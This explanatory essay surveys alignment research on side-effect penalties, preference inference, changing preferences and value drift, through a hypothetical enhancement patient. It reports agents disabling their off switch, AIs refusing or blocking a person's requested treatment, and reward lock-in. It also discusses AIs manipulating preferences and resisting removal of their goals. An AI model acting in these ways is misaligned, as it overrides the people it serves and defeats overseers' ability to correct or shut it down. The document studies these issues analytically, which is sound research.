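$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is how well the AI could do at goal $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and ∅ means doing nothing. The idea is that an action with a large effect on many goals, such as breaking expensive factory equipment, probably also affects whatever the designers really wanted. The goals don't have to be sensible, and in the gridworlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects.

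A version of the agent that planned with a perfect model of its world passed all five tests. When the researchers replaced its stepwise baseline with the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a worker. When they used the inaction baseline instead, it rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt.

For Joan, the result would depend on the AI's list of goals. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent trained to handle vases, clean and use factory equipment would be careful with anything that affected those jobs. By the same logic, a medical AI trained to set ordinary bones and treat ordinary hearts would be penalized for giving Joan unfamiliar ones, even if they helped her pursue her own goals, because the penalty measures only the AI's ability to pursue its goals.

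The AI would be penalised even if the new body were easier to treat, because the formula counts gains in what the AI can do as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this for safety. An AI penalised only for losses could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on increases what it can do. Krakovna and colleagues found that some agents penalised only for losses did disable their off switch. They also warn that penalising gains makes it harder for an agent to bring about desirable change, so the same penalty that helps people control the AI could make it less willing to help Joan.

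### Would the AI think that people had chosen to age?

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, take a different approach, which is to infer what people want from the world as the AI finds it. If a vase is still whole in a room where someone has been walking around, she has probably taken care not to break it. Their algorithm considers the possible pasts and looks for the preferences θ that make the present state $s_0$ most likely:

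$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$$

In one of their tests, a toy train ran along a track. An agent that penalised every departure from the starting state immediately broke the train to keep it in place. The new algorithm left the train running. It gave no weight to the train's position, because no preference about the position helped explain how the room came to look as it did.

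Everyone on record has aged, so an AI might mistake ageing for a preference. Whether it does depends on what it believes people could have done about ageing. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the present state as a choice among the states that people's past actions could have produced. For example, people must have been able to walk on a carpet for its cleanliness to suggest that they avoided doing so.

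Suppose the AI initially puts the chance that a given person minds ageing at 50%. If it knows that no treatment existed, her ageing is no evidence either way, and its estimate stays at 50%. But if it wrongly believes that she could have had a treatment, which 90% of people who minded ageing and nobody else would have taken, its estimate falls to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an AI that is wrong about the history of medicine could misjudge what people want.

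A mistake about time could have the same effect. In another test, Alice, the human in the simulation, has put two apples in a basket. If the algorithm assumes that she has had 100 steps to do this, it infers that she doesn't care much about apples. People have always aged, but they have had the tools to study ageing in cells and genes for only a few decades. An AI that ignored this might conclude that they had never tried very hard to prevent it.

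There is also evidence that people do mind. When the toy train was running and one of its batteries had been used, the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted to keep the train going. An algorithm could similarly infer from artificial hips, heart drugs and laboratories that study ageing that people want their bodies to work for longer, though not necessarily until they are 150.

An AI with an accurate history, then, should not infer that people chose to age. But it would also have no reason to protect features of human life that people value and never had the power to change. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm would not learn that people want oxygen in the air, because people didn't put it there. A conservative could likewise argue that people value the ordinary human lifespan, and that the algorithm would not learn this because they didn't choose it.

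Shah and colleagues also say the inferred preferences will usually favour keeping the world close to its present state. Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference for that reason. The toy train example is some evidence against this, but it doesn't involve a person making an irreversible decision while the AI watches.

### What followed, and what the tests cannot show

The gridworld experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Lindner and colleagues concluded in their 2021 review that offsetting was still an unsolved problem, because no existing baseline prevented harmful offsetting while allowing useful offsetting, such as closing the door.

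Later work showed that a penalty on side effects does little for people who need help. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, built a gridworld in which a person is trapped in a vat and the agent can free them by smashing it. In one layout, an agent with no penalty rescued the person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat was in its way. With a side-effect penalty, the rate fell to 0.3%. Adding a reward based on the agent imagining itself in the person's position raised it to 99.8%. Such a reward would give an AI a reason to save Joan if her operation went wrong, but it could also give the AI a reason to prevent the operation if it imagined the lunar body as something like being stuck in a vat.

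Researchers have since turned to agents built on language models. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most of this work tests whether models recognise risky actions or uses separate software to block them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation so that a group of weaker overseers can restrain a stronger agent. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. A penalty reduced the share of harmful favours in the paper's trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, partly because the agents refused to help more often. The share of favours they granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

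None of this shows how a powerful AI would treat Joan. In the 2018 experiments, the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and the researchers tuned the penalty using a score that already reflected which behaviour they wanted. The agents could move and push things, but they couldn't talk to anyone. A powerful AI could warn Joan about a risk her surgeons had missed. If she then cancelled the operation, that would be an effect of the AI's action, so a penalty on its own effects could give it a reason not to warn her.

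Better prediction could make the penalty harder to use. Lindner and colleagues note that in many real environments, small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. An AI that could foresee them would predict large changes to the world from almost anything it did. It would then do nothing if the penalty were heavy, and might cause real harm if it were light. Designers can reduce the problem by having the AI track only broad features. But an advanced AI might change which features it tracks, and then object to a change in Joan's bones that it would once have ignored.

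## Whose wishes count when an enhancement changes what a person wants?

Joan enjoys music and finds mathematics dull. The implant she has asked for would reverse this. Even an AI that ignored what is typical of human beings and went only by her wishes would have to decide whether to follow the wishes she has before the operation or those she would have after it.

Most methods of fitting AI to human preferences avoid this problem by assuming that preferences stay the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that even a personalised assistant serves what its user seems to want now and ignores later changes in the user or in society.

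### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent takes actions, moves between states of the world and collects rewards. That model has a single reward function. Theirs has a whole set of them:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

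S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions open to the AI. Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything in her mind that affects how she rates events, such as her tastes, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, so one action can change both. If the AI gives Joan the implant, it alters the hardware in her head, which is part of the state of the world, and her taste in pastimes, which is part of her cognitive state.

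Each reward function can rate any life, including one the person would live in a different cognitive state. Joan can judge a life spent on mathematics now, and after the operation she could judge the musical life she gave up. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

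Their main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, and he rates the first exposure at −100. Once he believed the theories, he would rate each further exposure at +100 and want the AI to keep showing them to him even if he stopped believing, so no policy is best for both versions of Bob.

### Three years with the implant

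Suppose Joan will spend the next three years on mathematics if she gets the implant and on music if she doesn't. The ratings below are invented.

| | A year of music | A year of mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Joan's present self | 5 | 2 |
| Joan's later self | 1 | 9 |

If the AI uses Joan's present ratings throughout, three years of music score 15 and three years of mathematics score 6, so it will refuse to give her the implant even though she asked for the change. If it has the power, it will also stop her surgeons, because her present ratings favour music no matter who performs the operation.

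This is a case of reward lock-in, an AI's tendency to keep people's preferences as they were when it learned them. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the AI learned what he liked, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he lost interest, it would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining the AI from time to time might not help, since Bob would tell it again that he wanted more.

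The AI could instead rate each year by the preferences Joan has while she lives through it. Music still scores 15, but mathematics now scores 27, so she gets her implant. However, her request doesn't affect these totals. Suppose her neighbour has the same tastes, would react to the implant in the same way and has never wanted one. The totals are again 27 and 15, so the AI has just as much reason to operate on the neighbour.

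This problem gets worse over longer periods. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than the best available average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about, however large the initial loss of reward. The neighbour would gain 4 points a year, so five years of gains would make up for an operation she rated at −20. If she had 110 more years to live, the AI would accept an operation she rated as low as −440.

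A more cautious AI might act only when both selves would be at least as well off as if it had done nothing. It would then refuse to give Joan the implant, because her present self rates the result at 6, compared with 15 without the implant. But it would not stop human surgeons who were ready to operate, because that would leave her later self with a score of 3 for music instead of 27 for mathematics. The AI does nothing in either case, so Joan can get the implant only if she finds a human surgeon.

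### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when preferences change. The table applies them to Joan's implant, assuming that only the AI can provide it.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self who lives through each moment | Implants, 27 to 15 | Gains by making people easier to please |
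| Final reward | The self at the end | Implants, 27 to 15 | Ignores objections from every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Refuses, 15 to 6 | Reward lock-in, and possible misery later |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have had without the AI | Refuses, 15 to 6 | Can't help her preferences improve on their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self who lives through each moment, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Refuses, because the implant alters them | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
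| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | Refuses, because the operation itself brings her no benefit | Plans badly, and some manipulation pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every self she could become | Refuses, because her present self would lose 9 points | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

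The last of these is the cautious AI described above, with a further condition. Among the policies that leave no self worse off than inaction would, the AI must choose one where no self could be made better off without making another worse off.

Two of the refusals depend on there being no other surgeon. If human surgeons would operate anyway, Joan would become the mathematician even without the AI. Under the natural shifts reward, mathematics then scores 27 and music 3, so the AI gets a higher reward by letting the surgeons operate. Under the constrained reward, it must let them operate, because stopping them would alter the course of her preferences.

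The privileged reward gives designers the most discretion. They might favor the wishes of Joan's present self, her later self, or a hypothetical self, as in coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives has one of two faults. Some can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they might not want, and the others would make the AI so cautious that it would do nothing in many situations. These weaknesses also appear in ordinary products. Video recommendation systems resemble the real-time objective because they are rewarded for every click. A system that looks only one step ahead may favour clickbait because it gets the click before users lose trust.

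These results come from small invented examples in which the AI knows every reward function and how each action would change it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the ambiguity remains even when the AI has full information. They still see some hope, since people usually find acceptable ways to help friends and relatives whose wishes change, without a theory of which wishes should take priority.

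### Adding the wish to become different

Joan wants the operation because she would like to enjoy mathematics, but her present ratings leave out this reason. It is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express it. The model's reward functions rate actions and states of the world, and they suggest extending these functions to rate a change from one reward function to another.

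Suppose the AI's model includes such a wish, and Joan's present self gives 10 points to becoming a mathematician by her own choice. Her present rating of the change rises from 6 to 16, which is higher than her 15 for music. Her later self prefers mathematics anyway, by 27 to 3. Both selves now favour the implant, so neither an AI that uses her initial ratings nor one that requires every self to agree has any reason to refuse. Giving the wish any value above 9 would have the same effect.

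The neighbour has no such wish. Her present rating of the change is still 6, and both of those AIs would leave her alone. But an AI that pursued real-time reward would still operate on her. Adding the wish settles the disagreement between Joan's two selves, but it doesn't fix an objective that lets the AI create the person who approves of what it did.

One way to protect the neighbour is to treat her meta-preferences as limits. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that an AI should pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change that person. Such a limit would rule out the neighbour's operation however much she later enjoyed the result. If the AI instead weighed her objection against the benefits, enough years of happy mathematics could outweigh it.

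Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having layers. Joan's desire to play music tonight is a short-term want, while her wish to be a mathematician belongs to the layer of identity, which covers long-term commitments about the kind of person to be. Between these two lie practical goals, and beneath them all lie general values. One of the proposed limits, called inner coherence, restricts the conflict between layers:

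$$D_0 + \gamma D_1 + \gamma^2 D_2 + \dots + \gamma^T D_T \leq \varepsilon$$

$D_t$ measures how far the layers recommend incompatible actions at time t, given Joan's circumstances and beliefs. The factor γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict the designers will tolerate over the whole period up to time T.

The implant would reduce Joan's conflict, since in the evenings she would want to do what she wants to be good at. But an AI could reduce it just as well by talking her out of her ambition, which would be cheaper and much safer than brain surgery. To choose, the AI would need to know which layer should give way. In Kanwal and Tran's example, someone works long hours to support a family and damages family life by doing so. They suggest that the practical goal should give way to the deeper commitment. The same reasoning favours Joan's implant, provided the AI recognises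 her ambition as a commitment and not a passing enthusiasm.

### How could an AI learn of the wish?

An AI that watched Joan's evenings would be misled by her ordinary behaviour. It would correctly conclude that she likes music and avoids mathematics, but it would miss what matters here. Carroll and colleagues note that methods for learning preferences from behaviour already make similar mistakes. Such a method could infer, for instance, that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

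Asking Joan would be better, although her answer might depend on how the AI asked. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when told its survival rate but turned against it when told the equivalent death rate. An AI could get a yes from Joan with "Would you like to love mathematics?" and a no with "Shall I take away your love of music?"

People also give different answers to the same question on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each person judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and they changed it more often when the choice was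 hard. Simple AI models were also worse at predicting the answers of less consistent people.

If a fifth of Joan's answers were slips of this kind, each independent of the others, the majority of five answers would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But repeating the question helps only with slips. Some of the participants seemed to be changing how they decided, for example by considering fewer facts about the patients, while others varied more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, and that it's hard to tell these apart from a record of choices. If Joan said yes on Monday and no on Thursday, the AI would have to ask why. Her choice would also be harder than the participants' decisions about strangers over a couple of weeks, because it would affect the rest of her own life.

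Other people's lives are another source of evidence. Carroll and colleagues outline a procedure in which researchers group people by cognitive state, learn a reward function for each group, and use records of people over time to learn how they move between states. Data from people who came to love mathematics after years of study could help the AI estimate Joan's later ratings. People who began studying it while they still found it dull would show that people can want a taste they lack. But the procedure works only if the data cover all the relevant states and changes, and there are no data yet on acquiring a love of mathematics in an afternoon because nobody has done it.

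Even complete and accurate ratings would leave out information the AI needs. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but after exercising she is glad of them and wants the AI to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. The two cases have the same numbers, yet many people would want the AI to help Diana and leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the ratings and the effects of each action can do both. Joan's numbers could likewise describe a device that replaced a love of music with a love of slot machines. To tell the two devices apart, the AI would have to know what the person now loved or how they came to love it.

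### Endorsement before the change

On the simplest account of endorsement, Joan's informed request is enough. This account respects her authority over her own life and protects her neighbour, who made no request, but it assumes that Joan can know what she is asking for.

The philosopher L. A. Paul questions this in her work on transformative experiences. As Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire*, these experiences teach people something they could not learn otherwise and change the standards by which they judge the experience. Paul asks of such choices, "Which set of preferences should you be most concerned with?" The implant fits this description. Joan's later rating of 9 doesn't tell her what it would be like to enjoy mathematics that much, and she can't find out now. She would have to guess how much a year of it would be worth to her, and once she knew, she would no longer judge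 it by her present tastes.

Blackford accepts that people may have to choose by the values they have now, but he doesn't think this commits them to keeping those values. People's present values usually include some openness to change, even in the values themselves. People have children, join the army and train as doctors knowing that they will come to care about different things. Joan would have a decisive reason to refuse the implant only if she also valued keeping her present values, and Blackford doubts that everyone does. An AI that recorded her liking for music but not her openness to change would have an incomplete list of her present values.

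Blackford admits that radical enhancement is a harder case, because nobody has been through it. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student has an aspiration, because she can watch doctors at work and form a rough idea of what she will become, while a young American who sets off for Europe to find herself is having an adventure, with no particular result in view. Blackford thinks radical enhancement is, for now, a high-risk adventure, and he recommends approaching it through moderate steps.

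Joan's implant would be a mixture of the two. She can spend a month with mathematicians and see what their lives are like, but she can't meet anyone who became one by surgery. Her 150-year life would be more of an adventure, since nobody that old exists for her to meet. Later patients could learn from Joan. If an AI stopped the first patients because they couldn't know enough to consent, later patients couldn't know enough either.

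Another objection to relying on prior consent comes from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Carroll and colleagues adapt. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he would dislike it if he became one. An AI that maximised his initial ratings would push him into poetry and keep him there, although by then he would rate every further step at −10. His original endorsement was sincere and allowed for unhappiness, but it still seems wrong for the AI to hold him to it once he wants to stop.

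The same could happen to Joan. Suppose the implant failed, and her later self rated each year of mathematics at −10. Her present self would still favour the change by 16 to 15, so an AI that considered only her earlier ratings would keep the implant running against her will. Her consent can justify starting the change without settling whether it should continue.

### Endorsement afterwards, or by both selves

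If the person who lives with the result should judge it, the AI could go by the preferences of Joan's later self. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit of this kind, called reflective endorsement, which allows only a small amount of dissatisfaction with the whole history, judged by the person's preferences at the end. A miserable poet would fail this test, and so would Joan if she regretted her implant.

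But the later self may approve only because of the change. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, a critic of radical enhancement, warns that someone could choose badly by her earlier values and still be glad afterwards, because the enhancement changed the values she judges by. A manufacturer could exploit this by making the implant produce contentment with itself as well as a taste for mathematics. Everyone who received it would then endorse the operation, including the neighbour who never agreed to it. Kanwal and Tran don't rely on later approval alone. They also want limits on manipulation and want people's changing values to rest on accurate beliefs.

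Requiring approval from both selves would protect the neighbour from the operation and Derek from a lifetime of poetry. It would also allow Joan's implant, as long as the AI knew about her wish to change. But a single unhappy possible self could veto any change, and Kanwal and Tran criticise Carroll and colleagues' strictest objective on these grounds. Doing nothing always passes the test, so in practice an AI might nearly always recommend it.

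Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a less strict way to include both. He proposes that people weight the values of their past, present and future selves and choose the option with the highest combined score. With the original ratings, and without Joan's wish to change, the implant scores higher if her later self gets more than about 27% of the weight and her present self gets the rest. This is easier to satisfy than a veto, but somebody has to set the weights. The neighbour's numbers are the same as Joan's, so at 30% an AI would operate on both of them. Weights suit a person making her own decision, but an AI that applied them on her behalf would also need her permission.

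### A fair process

These accounts all leave out how the change came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI should not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones. A plausible test of legitimacy is how far the person directs the change herself and whether she can slow, redirect or stop it.

Here are three ways Joan might get the implant. She might read about it for a year, talk to mathematicians and then ask for it. The manufacturer's recommendation system might show her videos praising it every night until she asked. Or someone might install it while she was under anaesthetic for something else. Her ratings before and after could be identical in all three cases. The first case is clearly legitimate, the third clearly isn't, and the second falls somewhere between, because she asked for the implant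 herself but the company did a lot to prompt her request.

This account distinguishes Joan from her neighbour without comparing totals, and it would let an AI treat a chosen implant differently from one that someone was tricked into. One difficulty is that someone who learns to love mathematics by studying it can quit after any lesson, but someone who gets an implant can change her mind after experiencing its effects only if it is reversible or she can try it first. Another is that a fair process doesn't guarantee a good result, since people can freely acquire tastes that ruin them.

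It is also hard to say how much outside influence makes a process unfair. Kanwal and Tran regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, and point out that schools shape children's values on purpose. An AI that accepted only preferences free of outside influence would have to reject nearly every preference, including Joan's love of music if she got it from her parents.

Preventing a legitimate change can be a wrong in itself. Most people would consider a government oppressive if it stopped people from taking up any pursuit that might alter their values, even if everyone was content with the values they had. Blackford suggests that if earlier generations had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that people now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war. An AI with reward lock-in and good foresight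 would be both motivated and able to prevent such changes.

The case for Joan's implant is strongest if she makes an informed request, controls the process, and can later decide whether the implant stays in. Her later approval should not excuse operating without her consent. If she does consent but comes to hate the result, she should not be held to her earlier choice. An AI that followed this approach would let her go ahead, but it would still need humans to judge borderline cases, such as the recommendation system.

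### Do bodies have values of their own?

All of this treats Joan's wishes as something in her mind, which the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks is too narrow. He argues that the body has its own goals, which evolution produced and which the brain is mostly unaware of. The body keeps blood pressure, temperature and blood sugar within certain ranges, repairs wounds and fights infection. Miller suggests that these goals could count as preferences that the body reveals by what it does, and that an AI that served only the brain, which is about 2% of the body by weight, would neglect most of the person.

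If bodies have values, Joan's body has a stake in her requests too. Her immune system might attack the implant, and many of the systems that keep her present body stable would resist its conversion into a lunar one. It is less clear whether her body would favour the lifespan treatment. It works constantly to stay alive, which seems to count in favour of the treatment. But Miller says that in evolutionary terms the body is a disposable carrier for genes, and such a carrier doesn't need to last until 150.

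A goal-preserving AI could take this argument further than Miller does. It might treat the body's normal ranges as preferences Joan never thought to mention, and protect them despite her stated wishes. It would then have a principled reason to do what an AI rewarded for typicality does by accident.

But the body's responses are a poor guide to what is good for the person. The immune system will attack a transplanted kidney that is keeping a patient alive, so doctors suppress it with drugs. Nobody thinks the doctors are overriding a legitimate objection. Regulation is also different from valuing, because a body that holds its temperature steady can't consider reasons for a different temperature or compare one life with another. The biological facts should instead inform Joan's decision, so she should know beforehand how her immune system is likely to react to the implant.

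Miller's examples support this more modest use. He says he would want a self-driving car about to crash to protect his eyes, brain and hands, because he reads, thinks and types for a living. A professional dancer might want more protection for the knees, ankles and spine. Their bodies are vulnerable in much the same ways, but their priorities differ because they want to do different things with their lives.

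## Would an AI that follows people's considered wishes allow them to change?

Joan's request for the implant is informed, but she can only know and consider so much. A powerful AI could try to work out what she would want if she understood the facts better and had thought about them longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the first very powerful AI should do this for everyone.

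### What people would want on reflection

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he asks for box A because he guesses it is there. Fred's decision is box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would estimate everyone's volition by modelling what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It would then act where those wishes agreed strongly enough.

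The clause about the people we wished we were matters most for enhancement. Yudkowsky explains it with another story about Fred, who hates Steve and has decided to kill him. Fred tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to stop hating one day. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. If people routinely modified themselves, Fred's regret over the murder after losing his hatred would seem as ordinary as his regret on opening the empty box.

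Joan's wish to love mathematics has the same form, so this AI would give weight to the person she hopes to become. The proposal also seems compatible with her other requests, since it does not mention a normal lifespan or a normal body. Yudkowsky gives ageing and death as his example of a rule of present life that he would change. He also takes "thought faster" to include thinking with more neurons, so the AI would consult an imaginary Joan who already had a kind of cognitive enhancement.

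The same clause can count against an enhancement. If Joan wanted the lunar body mainly to outdo a rival, and wished she were less competitive, the AI might conclude that she would stay on Earth if she were more like the person she wants to be. It might then refuse her even if she insisted. Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should give way if Fred still disagrees after hearing the argument, because people are bad at judging what others would want and too fond of meddling. He doesn't apply this rule to a powerful AI. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would not be helping him.

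### How other people's wishes could stop her

Even if all three changes fit Joan's own volition, that might not be enough, because the AI would act on the combined volition of humanity, which would give strangers a say in what happens to her body.

The AI would consider how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference held by 10%. He gives no formula, but if strengths simply added up, members of the minority would have to care, on average, more than six times as much as members of the majority. If, on reflection, 60% of people would mildly like radical enhancement to be available and 10% would be appalled to see human beings change form, the 10% could win.

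In the essay's original scheme, the AI also needed less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. It could heed a warning from people's remote future selves even if nobody alive could understand the reason. In Yudkowsky's example, if there were an 80% chance that those future selves would value cheesecake enormously, the AI should not fill people's lives with it, but probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already existed. If they valued the unmodified human body in the same way, the AI might have grounds to stop Joan's surgeons.

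Two days later, Yudkowsky decided against making this a starting rule. He feared it would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, so he moved it to a list of features that people might choose to add. Without it, an extrapolated majority could still forbid enhancement.

Yudkowsky argues against letting each person's volition govern her own life from the start, because people could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one but not back. Separate volitions would have no way to rewrite the rules between them. He also doubts that individualism is right in every case. For instance, a baby's own extrapolated wishes might not include growing into a human adult. He declines to write a bill of rights into the AI because he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Humanity's combined volition might adopt morphological freedom as a right,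 but the design does not guarantee it.

It does offer Joan some protection if people remain divided. Where humanity's future is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. Yudkowsky also expects the combined volition to set a few general background rules rather than manage individual lives. So if considered opinion about enhancement stayed split, the AI would probably neither supply the implant nor stop a surgeon from fitting it. It would block Joan only if considered opinion turned firmly against her.

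As a last safeguard, someone trustworthy could review the predicted outcome and either approve it or shut the AI down. Yudkowsky takes this seriously but asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagines Americans in 1800 looking at their country in 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled at marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led there. A judge disgusted by lunar bodies could make the same mistake.

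### An AI that changes the values it serves

Coherent extrapolated volition is meant as a starting point. The AI would consult the people alive when it began work and might then replace itself with whatever they preferred. The AI engineer Roger Dearnaley considers what would happen over the following centuries with an AI whose permanent goal is to serve human values, whatever those are, and which keeps improving its estimate of them.

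He begins by arguing that genes supply some of our values, such as hunger and a sense of fairness, and that upbringing shapes the rest. French and American people, for example, have the same biological appetites but different attitudes to food. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, similarly argues that realistic models of human values should treat those values as malleable, partly because they change as people grow up. An AI with great influence over education, entertainment and conversation would therefore help create the values it was trying to serve.

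An AI that guards its goal of giving people what they want can still let those wants change, just as someone whose goal is to wear the latest fashions buys new clothes every year without changing her goal. The AI may even gain by making people's wants simple and easy to satisfy.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied a related danger, that an agent learning new values may manipulate the learning process to suit the values it already has. He found a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but acknowledged that this design might be too restrictive. Dearnaley's problem is broader, because even an AI that gained nothing by influencing people would still influence them through its ordinary work.

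Upbringing can change people only within limits, most of which genetic engineering and brain implants would remove. Dearnaley expects that within a century of superhuman AI arriving, engineers could turn a human being into something close to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. An instruction to serve human values would then no longer give an AI a fixed goal, since almost anything could become a human value.

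The changes may look harmless. Suppose psychopathy is largely genetic, as some psychologists believe, and affects between 2% and 4% of people. Most other people would want doctors to edit the relevant genes in affected babies, and an AI that served the majority would help. Within a few generations, nobody it served would have the psychopaths' values. Dearnaley thinks this would happen and would probably approve of it, though it makes him uneasy. Each later change could win approval in the same way, until people had values that the first generation would have rejected.

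### An anchor or endless drift

Dearnaley looks at several ways to keep the values an AI serves from drifting. The AI could serve the values that people would have had without its influence, but nobody could say what those were once AI had transformed society. It could serve the values people held just before superhuman AI arrived, but those people had hardly thought about implants or redesigned bodies. It could also average people's values over a long period, but he argues that this would only slow the drift.

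A simple model shows why. Suppose one human value is a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by 1 at random in each generation. After 100 generations it will typically be about 10 away from where it started, and the distance will keep growing. If averaging halved the size of each step, the value would be just as far away after 400 generations. A regulariser that pulls the value back towards its starting point works differently:

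$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + \eta_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the value in generation $t$, $\eta_t$ is the random step and $k$ is the strength of the pull. If $k$ is 0.1, the typical distance levels off at about 2.3.

Dearnaley argues that such a pull would have to be part of the AI's permanent goal, because otherwise it could erode as people changed. But an AI with this goal would resist anyone who tried to remove the pull, including a later humanity that had thought carefully and disagreed with its ancestors. He calls this a "posthumous veto", and it amounts to reward lock-in for a whole species. Without a permanent pull, he expects people to eventually drift beyond anything their ancestors would recognise as human.

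Designers could postpone the choice if they knew how to build an AI that let people correct even its basic goal. Dearnaley thinks people would still have to settle the goal before they had changed too much themselves. He sees no rational way to choose between the veto and the drift. He suspects that a person's choice depends on whether they are drawn to new things or afraid of them, and that people would divide about evenly.

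### A test based on survival with stone tools

Dearnaley's tentative compromise, which he calls evolved-values learning, would leave humanity free to change in some directions but not others. He considers tying the AI to the present human genome, which would give it a definite reference point, but he doesn't want to impose that forever. He instead proposes a broader condition. If people change their genes in a way that changes their values, the new values count only if those people could thrive in some natural environment with nothing better than stone tools. That environment could be the African savannah, but it could also be northern Eurasia, the sea for people with suitable bodies, or a planet that settlers had made habitable.

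The AI would serve the values people had at the time and use evolved instincts to break ties. But if a genetic change had altered someone's values and failed the test, the AI would go by the values that person would have had without the change. It would do the same for values that came from an implant, and it would disregard values produced by addiction, trauma or lies. Values acquired through ordinary upbringing and experience would still count.

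Dearnaley tries the test on a genetic change that would stop people from dehumanising their enemies unless the enemies had done it first. Groups with this change would start fewer wars but could still defend themselves, so they should be able to compete with unmodified groups, and their new values would pass. Simply removing the genes for psychopathy would fail, because psychopaths would prosper again if they reappeared among trusting people. The AI would have to keep giving weight to what the missing psychopaths would have wanted. Dearnaley admits this is inconvenient but keeps the rule.

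For Joan's requests, much depends on whether a change alters what she wants.

| Change | Effect on her values | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy life to 150 | None intended | Count her wish for it |
| Lunar body | None intended | Count her wish for it |
| Talent for mathematics from an implant | None intended | Allow it |
| Taste for mathematics from an implant | Changes them | Give the new taste no weight |
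| Taste for mathematics from years of study | Changes them | Give the new taste full weight |

The lifespan treatment is not a problem, because Dearnaley restricts changes to people's values, not their bodies. Joan might want different things in her second century, but she would have learned to want them from experience, so her new wishes would count.

Nobody could live on the Moon with stone tools, because it has no air. That would not rule out Joan's lunar body unless the body altered her values. If its designers had also edited her genes to make her dislike Earth, the AI would ignore that dislike. Dearnaley does want a good part of humanity to keep bodies that could survive the collapse of civilisation. This might limit how many people followed Joan, but it is no reason to stop her from going.

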